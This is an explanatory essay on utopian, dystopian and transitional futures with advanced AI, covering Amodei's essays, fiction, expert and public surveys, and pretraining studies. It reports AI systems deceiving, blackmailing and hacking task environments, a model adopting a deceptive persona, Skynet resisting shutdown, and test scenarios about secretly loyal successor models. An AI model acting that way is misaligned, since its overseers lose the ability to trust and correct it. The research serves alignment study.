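# Utopia, dystopia and the transition to advanced AI

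## The question and the terms it needs

Most writing about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change human society describes extremes, either a society of plenty in which machines do most of the work and people live long, healthy and free lives, or tyranny or the death of everyone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described both. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a civilisation that defeats most diseases and lifts billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years of building very capable AI. Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that humanity might instead "succumb to slavery and destruction".

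The two essays are consistent. Amodei thinks that the good society can exist but that humanity has to survive a dangerous transition first. This is a third view, alongside the cheerful picture and the bleak one, and it places most of the danger in the transition. Whether it is correct matters for decisions that governments and companies are making now, such as how fast to develop AI and who should control it.

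### Three separate questions

Arguments about the future of AI often mix up the questions of which end states are possible, how likely each one is, and which path leads to a good one.

Physics and biology set some of the limits on what is possible, and superhuman intelligence does not remove them. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that even an AI far beyond human ability would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can promise it would cure ageing or restore the climate. Amodei also admits, at the end of the hopeful essay, that he does not know whether the world it describes is realistic.

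In January 2026 Amodei answered all three questions. He said that the good society is possible and that the odds of reaching it are "good". He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because rival companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian states would carry on regardless. He preferred to deny those states advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to build more carefully. A reader could accept the first two answers without accepting the third, and think instead that a negotiated pause would improve the odds further, or that export controls will only make the race more bitter. Someone who puts the odds at one in ten could also support the same export controls, precisely because the odds are so low.

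The odds depend on the path, though. Amodei claims they are good if people act decisively and carefully, which is compatible with poor odds if the world carries on as it is. Some disagreements over the probability of disaster probably arise because one person is thinking of a well-governed transition and the other is thinking of the present one.

### End states, good and bad

The *end state* is the lasting condition of society after the most rapid changes brought by AI are over. Things still happen then, but the basic arrangements (who holds power, how people make a living, whether there are people at all) have settled. The *transition* is the period before the end state, when AI goes from assisting people to surpassing them at most tasks, and institutions adjust or fail to adjust.

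It is unclear how sharp the boundary will be. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the transition may be a series of upheavals, each following from a new AI-enabled breakthrough, rather than a single great step. They also mention the opposite possibility, defended by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that AI will be a "normal technology" whose effects are profound, but no more so than the internet's, and slow enough for societies to adapt. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the transition is much less dangerous, and less is at stake in much of the argument about it.

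A *utopia* is an ideal or nearly ideal society. The word has a deservedly bad reputation. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, notes that many of the perfect societies proposed since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian to modern readers. This is a reason to doubt any detailed blueprint for an ideal society, but it doesn't show that all futures are equally good.

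A *dystopia* is a society in which people live badly because of oppression, degradation or the loss of any say over their own lives. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. Discussions of AI risk tend to lump the two together as "doom", which is fine for some purposes. The term *existential catastrophe* deliberately covers both extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But extinction and dystopia have different causes. An engineered disease could kill everyone without any oppression, while a dystopia needs a living population and usually a working state and economy. Protection against one can also increase the danger of the other, and this trade-off is hard to describe if both are simply called "doom". Amodei, for example, worries that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, but also that an overreaction to that threat would lead to an autocratic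 surveillance state.

Dystopia also differs in that people can sometimes get out of it. Tyrannies have ended through revolt, defeat in war, or the tyrant's death. *Lock-in* occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically irreversible. A dystopia with lock-in is an existential catastrophe, whereas one without it may be terrible for a century and then end. Lock-in need not be bad in itself. Amodei hopes for something very like it, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep a durable upper hand over autocracies. The worry is that people will make arrangements permanent before anyone knows whether they are good.

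A future can also be rich and still dystopian. Amodei expects AI to cure diseases and bring economic growth, but he explicitly declines to assume that a society able to cure cancer and abolish poverty would be decent in other ways. He thinks AI by its nature favours health and the relief of poverty, because more intelligence makes those problems easier to solve, but he sees no strong reason to think that it favours democracy or peace in the same way. AI can help either side in a conflict, and it will probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. So everything he predicts about medicine in the optimistic essay could come true in a state that reads all its citizens' messages.

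A dystopia may not require a tyrant. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a case in which AI systems constantly watch people and tell them what to do and say at every moment. Amodei calls this "a 'good' life but one that lacks freedom or any pride of accomplishment". These people would be doing very well by ordinary measures of income and health, and they might report being happy. Whether theirs is a dystopia depends on what one thinks a good life consists of, so engineers alone cannot settle the possibility question.

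### The kinds of AI at issue

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system might pursue a goal nobody gave it, or reach the right goal by means its users would have forbidden. The definition doesn't require the intentions to be good, so a perfectly aligned AI controlled by a dictator does what the dictator wants. Amodei therefore lists AI that acts against people and AI that helps someone seize power as separate dangers, and progress on the first does little to reduce the second.

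Amodei prefers the term *powerful AI* to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which he finds imprecise and too full of hype. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and programming. It can use the same tools as a person working remotely, including video, a keyboard and the internet. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when a sensible employee would. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it can run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

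The number of copies matters a great deal. The world is used to individual brilliant scientists and can cope with one, but in the later essay Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million of them appearing around 2027, and to consider how a national security adviser would view that.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. A program that is superhuman at only one thing, as DeepMind's AlphaGo was at the board game Go, does not count. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. By AGI they mean a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. One copy of Amodei's powerful AI would fall somewhere between their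 AGI and their superintelligence. Millions of copies working together might already meet their definition of superintelligence, since it allows for a collective.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work. Each improvement makes AI cleverer or cheaper to run, which speeds up the research that leads to the next one. The loop would add to growth that is already very fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate from the trends of the past decade that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 for the same money, spending on it rises by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", the computing power available after allowing for better methods.

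Growth is exponential when a quantity is multiplied by the same factor every year. With a strong enough feedback loop, the growth rate itself rises. Write *A* for the ability of AI systems and *k* for a constant. If d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, every doubling takes the same time. If the feedback makes it d*A*/d*t* = *kA*², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. These periods add up to two years, at which point *A* becomes infinite in the equation. This is called hyperbolic growth, and the idea of a technological "singularity" comes from it.

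No real system reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before that, though they say nobody knows where. In 2024 Amodei expected the loop to matter less than people imagine, because laboratory experiments, missing data and human institutions would still slow progress however clever the AI was. By January 2026 he was writing that the loop had started, and that AI might be one or two years from building its successor on its own. His 2024 point about bottlenecks could still hold for medicine or construction, but it applies less to AI research, much of which happens on computers.

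### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, now finish work that takes people days. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the time people need for software tasks that an AI has an even chance of solving, as Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In January Amodei cited about four hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new figure as about a working week, doubling about every 3.6 months. The scale is uneven (Fithian finds the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours), and models do worse where no computer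 can check the answer. When models designed new AI tests for METR, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Computers can check mathematics, and the results there are startling. In September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math*. On 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted a further Navier–Stokes proof and, from the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and an internal AI model, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the best-known open problem in mathematics. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians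 verified every step with several proof-checking programs, Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Amodei's examples of what powerful AI would do included proving unsolved theorems.

AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders cannot easily determine which is right, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic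 has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Alignment is imperfect. Amodei lists deception, blackmail, and cheating by hacking the software environment of a task among the behaviours that researchers have seen in AI systems, and he describes training as "more an art than a science".

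## What fiction shows and what forecasters expect

Most people encountered intelligent machines in novels and films long before they used one. The writers were seldom trying to predict anything, but each well-known work describes a specific mechanism by which technology makes a society better or worse. Readers can examine that mechanism without believing the plot.

### The mechanisms in seven works

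Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, describe a galactic civilisation in which artificial Minds run the ships and habitats. The Minds are kind and vastly cleverer than the humans who live with them. Machines make whatever anyone asks for, so the Culture has no money and hardly any laws, and its citizens live for centuries and spend the time on games, parties and travel. The humans could not overrule the Minds, so this way of life depends on the Minds staying benevolent, which Banks mostly takes for granted.

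In *Star Trek*, which began on television in 1966, humanity reaches plenty by a harsher route. Its 24th-century humans have machines that produce food and goods on demand, and they have given up money. But the film *First Contact* (1996) shows Earth about ten years after a third world war that killed 600 million people, and the recovery begins only when passing aliens notice an inventor's test flight and land. In Georgia Tech's *Fascinating* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Riedl discusses two examples of how the series treats work. In a 1960s episode, "The Ultimate Computer", an AI takes over the running of the starship and the crew wonder what they will do with themselves. In the later series, the ship's computer could do most of the crew's jobs, but the crew carry on doing them, and Riedl concludes that a society can choose to keep human judgment. It can, but the choice has no downside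 for the fictional crew, whereas a shipping company that kept its human crews might not last long if its competitors got rid of theirs.

E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is about dependence. Each person lives alone in an underground room, where the Machine provides air, food, music and conversation with distant friends. Nobody has to force them to stay. Over the generations, people lose the ability to live any other way, and eventually no one understands the whole Machine. It develops faults, people get used to them, and when the Machine stops, they die.

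In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows embryos in bottles, stunts some to suit them to dull jobs, trains children to like the class they belong to, and gives adults casual sex and a drug called soma. Almost everyone is content but has little freedom to become something else. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the ruling Party governs through fear instead. Two-way "telescreens" watch Party members at home, and the Thought Police arrest people for their opinions. Orwell's hero can only guess how often anyone is watching him, since human watchers could hardly follow everybody at once. AI systems could, so the novel understates how closely a modern dictator could watch people.

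The *Terminator* films (1984 onwards) are about revolt. The American military hands its defences to a computer network called Skynet, which becomes self-aware. When its operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war, and its robots then hunt the survivors.

Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003) is useful because it compares two societies that have much the same technology but differ in who owns it. It opens in a fast-food restaurant, where a program called Manna directs the staff through headsets, one small step at a time. Other employers adopt it, and eventually robots take the jobs. In the United States, the people who own the robots keep the proceeds, and the government houses everyone else in bare dormitories. In Australia, a new community gives every member an equal share in its robots and resources, and everybody lives comfortably off them. Brain chose both outcomes, so the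 comparison illustrates how ownership could matter but isn't evidence that it would. Even his good society has features that many readers would resist, including a rule that nothing is anonymous.

### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorts the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives (*immortality*) but fear losing their identity in the process (*inhumanity*). They hope for a life free of work (*ease*) but fear becoming redundant (*obsolescence*). They hope that AI will fulfil their desires (*gratification*) but fear that people will then no longer need each other (*alienation*). They hope that AI will give them power over others (*dominance*) but fear that it will turn on them (*uprising*). Control connects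 each hope to its fear. In *Manna*, for example, the same robots bring ease to people who control them and obsolescence to people who don't.

The seven works fit the scheme as follows. The last column gives what each work tells of the transition.

| Work | Hopes and fears | How the society came about |
|---|---|---|
| Culture novels | Ease, gratification, immortality | Thousands of years before the stories |
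| *Star Trek* | Ease, with some fear of obsolescence | A world war, then contact with aliens |
| "The Machine Stops" | Gratification that ends in alienation | Hardly any explanation |
| *Brave New World* | Gratification at the price of inhumanity | War and economic collapse, in a few lines of backstory |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | Dominance | Nuclear war and revolution, in records the Party has falsified |
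| *Terminator* films | Dominance that ends in uprising | An instant decision by Skynet, then a long war |
| *Manna* | Ease in Australia, obsolescence in America | Step by step in America, mostly offstage in Australia |

Some of the works fit Cave and Dihal's typology badly. Forster's people do suffer from alienation, but they die because they have forgotten how to live without the Machine, which none of the four fears quite covers. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* fits even less well. The typology pairs the hope of dominance with the fear that machines will rebel, but Orwell's telescreens work exactly as the Party wants. The dominance the Party hopes for is a nightmare for everyone it rules. Because the typology treats "us" as a single group, it has no counterpart to Amodei's distinction between AI that acts against people and AI that helps someone seize power.

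As the last column of the table shows, these works contain little detail about the transition. Banks and Forster leave it out almost entirely, and Huxley and Orwell use it as background. In *Star Trek*, the arrival of aliens resolves the hardest part. Only Brain follows ordinary institutions (employers, courts, welfare) as they change one after another, and he does so mainly for the society that goes wrong. People who get their ideas about AI from fiction will therefore have seen many end states but very few ways of reaching one. Scenario forecasts such as *AI 2027* are partly an attempt to supply the missing steps.

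### Whether stories are evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, complained in 2007 that whenever he brought up the subject, people replied with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He called this generalising from fictional evidence. Hardly any of these people believed the films were true, but they treated the films as a kind of historical precedent, as though the events had happened on another planet and might now be repeated here.

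Part of his objection is that storytellers choose their material for reasons unrelated to probability. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out and nothing takes its place. That may be much more likely than a war in which human heroes beat the robots, but it would be dull to watch. The novelist and historian Ada Palmer describes a similar bias about politics in Liu, Palmer and Erkers's *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026). Empires are easy to write about because a few characters hold all the power, while a republic with dozens of interlocking offices is very hard to make exciting. As a result, science fiction readers have encountered many emperors and few committees, which is unfortunate if a good outcome depends on committees.

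Yudkowsky's deeper objection is about where hypotheses come from. *The Matrix* describes one very specific future out of an astronomical number of possible ones. He suggested treating it as a 100-bit claim, one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, which would need about 98 bits of evidence before it was worth discussing, and the film provides none. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped nearly all the work of narrowing down the possibilities and has let a scriptwriter set the terms of the debate. People then discuss who would win the war instead of what other kinds of artificial mind there could be or what people could do in advance.

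A forecaster can also say "I don't know", or give one outcome 30% and another 20%, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. Details make a story more convincing while making it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in experiments published in 1983. In the best known, they described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

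Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The average estimates were 0.14% and 0.47%. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, presumably because it supplied a reason for the break and so made a better story.

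A story can be unlikely as a whole even when each step in it is likely. Suppose a story about AI has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

This calculation can mislead in the other direction, though. The steps of a real sequence are often not independent. If each one makes the next 95% likely, the ten together have a 60% chance. And 11% is the probability of only one plot, when others could lead to the same ending. Five mutually exclusive plots, each with an 11% chance, would make that ending more likely than not. So even if the events of *The Terminator* are extremely improbable, that is very little evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

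A story can be useful even if it is improbable. For example, it can raise a possibility that nobody had considered, which people can then investigate by other means. "The Machine Stops" is not evidence that people will become helpless, but it raises the question of whether workers who rely on AI lose their skills, which researchers can measure. Yudkowsky himself accepted a version of this in the discussion that followed his 2007 argument. He said that people who read no science fiction tend to assume the future will be the present with jetpacks, because they have only come across one picture of it.

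Readers can also learn what they value from stories. Almost everyone in *Brave New World* is content, so a reader who is repelled by it learns that they care about more than contentment. This is a thought experiment of the kind philosophers often use, so it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever grow embryos in bottles. The weakness is that the author controls the details. Huxley made his happy citizens shallow. If he had also given them good books and deep friendships, some readers would have changed their minds, so it helps to ask which detail causes the reaction.

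Critics have since accused Yudkowsky himself of arguing from stories. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that almost every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that one of the book's three parts is wholly about a fictional AI named Sable. It seems fair to hold him to this standard, because a parable can make an argument easier to follow, but the argument has to hold without it.

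Imagination also fails in ways that are only obvious later. Palmer's example is the 14th-century poet Petrarch, who thought humanity would find it easier to end war than plague. So far the opposite has happened, which is at least consistent with Amodei's guess that AI will do more for health than for peace.

### What AI researchers expect

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, thinks the utopians and the doomsayers are both wrong. In *When It Comes To AI, Think Protopia, Not Utopia Or Dystopia*, he adopts "protopia", the futurist Kevin Kelly's word for a world that gets very slightly better every year. People in the 1950s imagined flying cars but got decades of small improvements to ordinary ones. Gradual improvement describes most technologies well, but the idea is harder to apply to AI, which on METR's measure doubles the length of the tasks it can do about every 3.6 months.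 Shermer also argues that computers will never turn on people because nobody has built jealousy or a desire for revenge into them. But a machine could harm people without hating them, because they were in the way of some goal, and the cases of deception and blackmail that Amodei lists happened without anyone programming in a desire for revenge.

Still, forecasters should be able to choose outcomes between utopia and dystopia, and one survey let them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey team, most of whom worked at the research group AI Impacts, asked them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: "extremely good" (for example,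 fast-growing human flourishing), moderately good, roughly neutral, moderately bad and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

The median researcher gave a 10% probability to an "extremely good" outcome and 5% to an "extremely bad" one. The mean for "extremely bad" was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. While 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half of these optimists gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Well over half of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. About two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

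The answers date from October 2023, before AI had almost any of its current abilities, so they are best read as history. They still seem to be the newest published results of their kind, though Grace wrote in July 2025, replying to AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

Older surveys give a rough idea of the trend. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31%. In 2016 the median researcher gave 20% to an extremely good outcome, twice the later figure, and 5% to an extremely bad one, which has not changed since. Grace and colleagues also quote a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, whose medians for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. (Medians need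 not add up to 100%.) The three middle outcomes total 53 points and the two extremes 22, so those researchers' expectations were mostly closer to Shermer's than to the futures in Banks or *The Terminator*.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The figure was 73% for both dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality. Scenarios in which AI systems with the wrong goals cause a catastrophe or push humans out of decisions ranked lower. The researchers were therefore more concerned about the dangers in Orwell and *Manna* than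 about an AI like Skynet. Their answers don't show whether they rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it would be terrible.

Newer surveys of experts use different questions and respondents. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a June 2026 study in which a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within about five years. These results look much worse than the AI Impacts figures because the study defined catastrophe broadly, as either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a large cyberattack or a bad hurricane could cause.

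The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters about the benefits of AI. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel thinks rapid progress could mean over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and ten more years of life expectancy. The panel was less hopeful that people would enjoy these gains. This worry is nearly the reverse of what Huxley imagined, which was people who were happy but had lost everything else.

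### What the public expects

The public is gloomier than the experts. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. The figures a year earlier were 50%, 10% and 38%, so opinion hardly changed during a year of very fast progress. In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that over 7,300 adults surveyed in October gave an average score of 42 on a scale where 100 is the most positive. They expected AI to grow the economy but not to create jobs.

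The gap between experts and the public is widest on jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 73% of experts and 23% of the public are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 69% and 21% for the economy and 84% and 44% for medical care. Experts may understand the technology better, but they are also more likely to make money from it, and these percentages don't show which matters more.

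In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tried to find out where such disagreements come from by putting mostly the same questions to the public and to its own staff. It found that 39% of American adults and 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of American workers, but over half of the staff, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the researchers questioned 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August, and that when they fed the answers into an economic model, the public's beliefs implied American growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the staff's implied 17.1%.

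Among both Anthropic staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. The staff expect much more automation, but they do not seem to have a more optimistic view of what it does to workers. If they are right about the pace, the public's fears about jobs become more reasonable. But Anthropic sells AI, its employees chose to work there, and few of the questions were about whether the result would be good.

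Anthropic (2026) asked more directly about hopes and fears in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025. The most common hope was curing diseases such as cancer, which 48% put in their top three. The most common fear was losing jobs, at 64%, followed by people becoming dependent on AI for their thinking, at 56%. *Manna* depicts the first of these fears and "The Machine Stops" the second. A Chinese account of the results, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), notes that respondents worried about crime, surveillance and terrorism far more often than about AI acting on its own, despite decades of films about killer robots.

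Hope and fear about AI also mostly occur in the same people. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked to users of the company's Claude models in 159 countries, and they did not divide into optimists and pessimists. One lawyer in Israel used AI to review contracts and feared losing the ability to read them. These people had chosen to use Claude and to be interviewed by it, so they do not represent humanity as a whole, but the AI researchers who gave some probability to both extremes had a similarly mixed outlook.

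### How much weight the probabilities can bear

Individual experts give very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, says 10% to 20%, and also says anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

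Averaging survey answers helps only if their errors point in different directions. The choice of whom to ask can matter more than anything else. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question about extinction that AI Impacts had asked researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% before the event, against 16.2% for the researchers. People who go to an event about existential risk are presumably more worried than those who don't. Specialists differ too. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%.

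Wording also matters. When extinction was the example of the worst of five outcomes, the mean answer in the AI Impacts survey was 9%. When the team asked some of the same researchers directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the mean was 16.2%. The first mean was lower even though respondents were told to assume that the machines get built, which should have raised it. The median was 5% both times, so the difference in means comes from the people who gave high answers.

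The answers even show a hint of the Linda effect. Another version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause either outcome, so the answers should have been lower. Instead, 51% of those who saw the narrower question gave it at least about a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broader one. Tversky and Kahneman would have predicted a gap in this direction, but different people answered the two versions and the gap is small enough to be luck.

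*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question. The typical answer was 10%. Since the models learned from what people have written, including the surveys and probably the novels, their answers seem to reflect human opinion more than they provide independent evidence.

Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction, but we can check how well the people who give these numbers have predicted progress in AI. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents put the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics among the most distant of 39 tasks, more than ten years off. AI solved one, Navier–Stokes, within three years. Another group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the group's median forecast of 2025 results on tests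 of AI research ability was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of this group also gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their accuracy is a reason to listen to them about how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to listen to them about what happens to humanity afterwards, because someone can predict test scores very well without knowing anything about how governments will behave.

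The surveys show that serious worry is common among the people who build AI. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The surveys are much less informative about what to do. The AI Impacts question doesn't specify whether governments regulate AI, whether companies slow down or who owns the machines, so each respondent had to make assumptions about these things without stating them. It also doesn't separate the end state from the transition. A researcher who expects a wonderful society if humanity gets through the next twenty years could give the same 20% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome as one who expects a smooth transition to a miserable society.

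## How stories about AI influence its development

Stories about AI can change the future even when they are poor evidence about it. Chatbots are trained on human writing, including novels about murderous robots, so these stories might affect how chatbots behave. Stories might also affect people, because investors and governments act on the futures that company leaders and campaigners describe. Researchers know much more about the effect on chatbots because they can test it experimentally.

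### From a story to a model's behaviour

Companies train large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. To predict the next line of a story about a robot, it has to learn how robots in stories tend to behave. In *post-training*, the company trains it on example conversations and rewards good answers, so that it acts as a helpful assistant. Some developers add *midtraining* in between, on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents.

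Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A user then talks to something like a character in a story the model is writing. If they are right, it matters which characters the model associates with the words "AI assistant". Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account, mentions the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as unwelcome associations.

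*Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly. The text need not be fiction. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* recounts that Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from transcripts that safety researchers had published. Alexander Turner, who studies the hypothesis at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that real models' misbehaviour looks suspiciously like what people had predicted online. But those predictions may simply have been right, or researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for.

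### Training models on different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and processed about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The baseline model got ordinary web text. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about evil machines, which took out about 9% of the documents. Two more got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and chose well for one model and badly for the other. The team also trained versions that got the synthetic documents only near the end of training.

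They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the bad action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The team held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

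| Text about AI in training | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added late | 67–74% | 60–68% | 42–43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good behaviour added late | 1–6% | 1–4% | 9–14% |

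The last column gives the scores when the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to the held-out questions and survived post-training. Negative text about AI, spread throughout training, raised the score from 45% to 51% but made no difference on the held-out questions. A model answering at random would score 50%, so 51% is weak evidence that the model favoured bad actions, unlike scores of 67% to 74%.

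After post-training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout did better than the baseline, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may learn more easily what to avoid. The negative text made the finished model worse only when it came late in training, and developers choose which text to use at that stage. So the results don't support advising people to stop writing about dangerous AI.

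Fiction worked poorly as a remedy. A set of 5,219 out-of-copyright stories, rewritten to include a kindly AI (Huckleberry Finn gains a cheerful AI companion, for example), helped much less than documents about specific high-stakes choices. This may be because most of the stories' text is plot and scenery. The model may also be too small to generalise from a low-stakes story to a decision such as one about its own shutdown.

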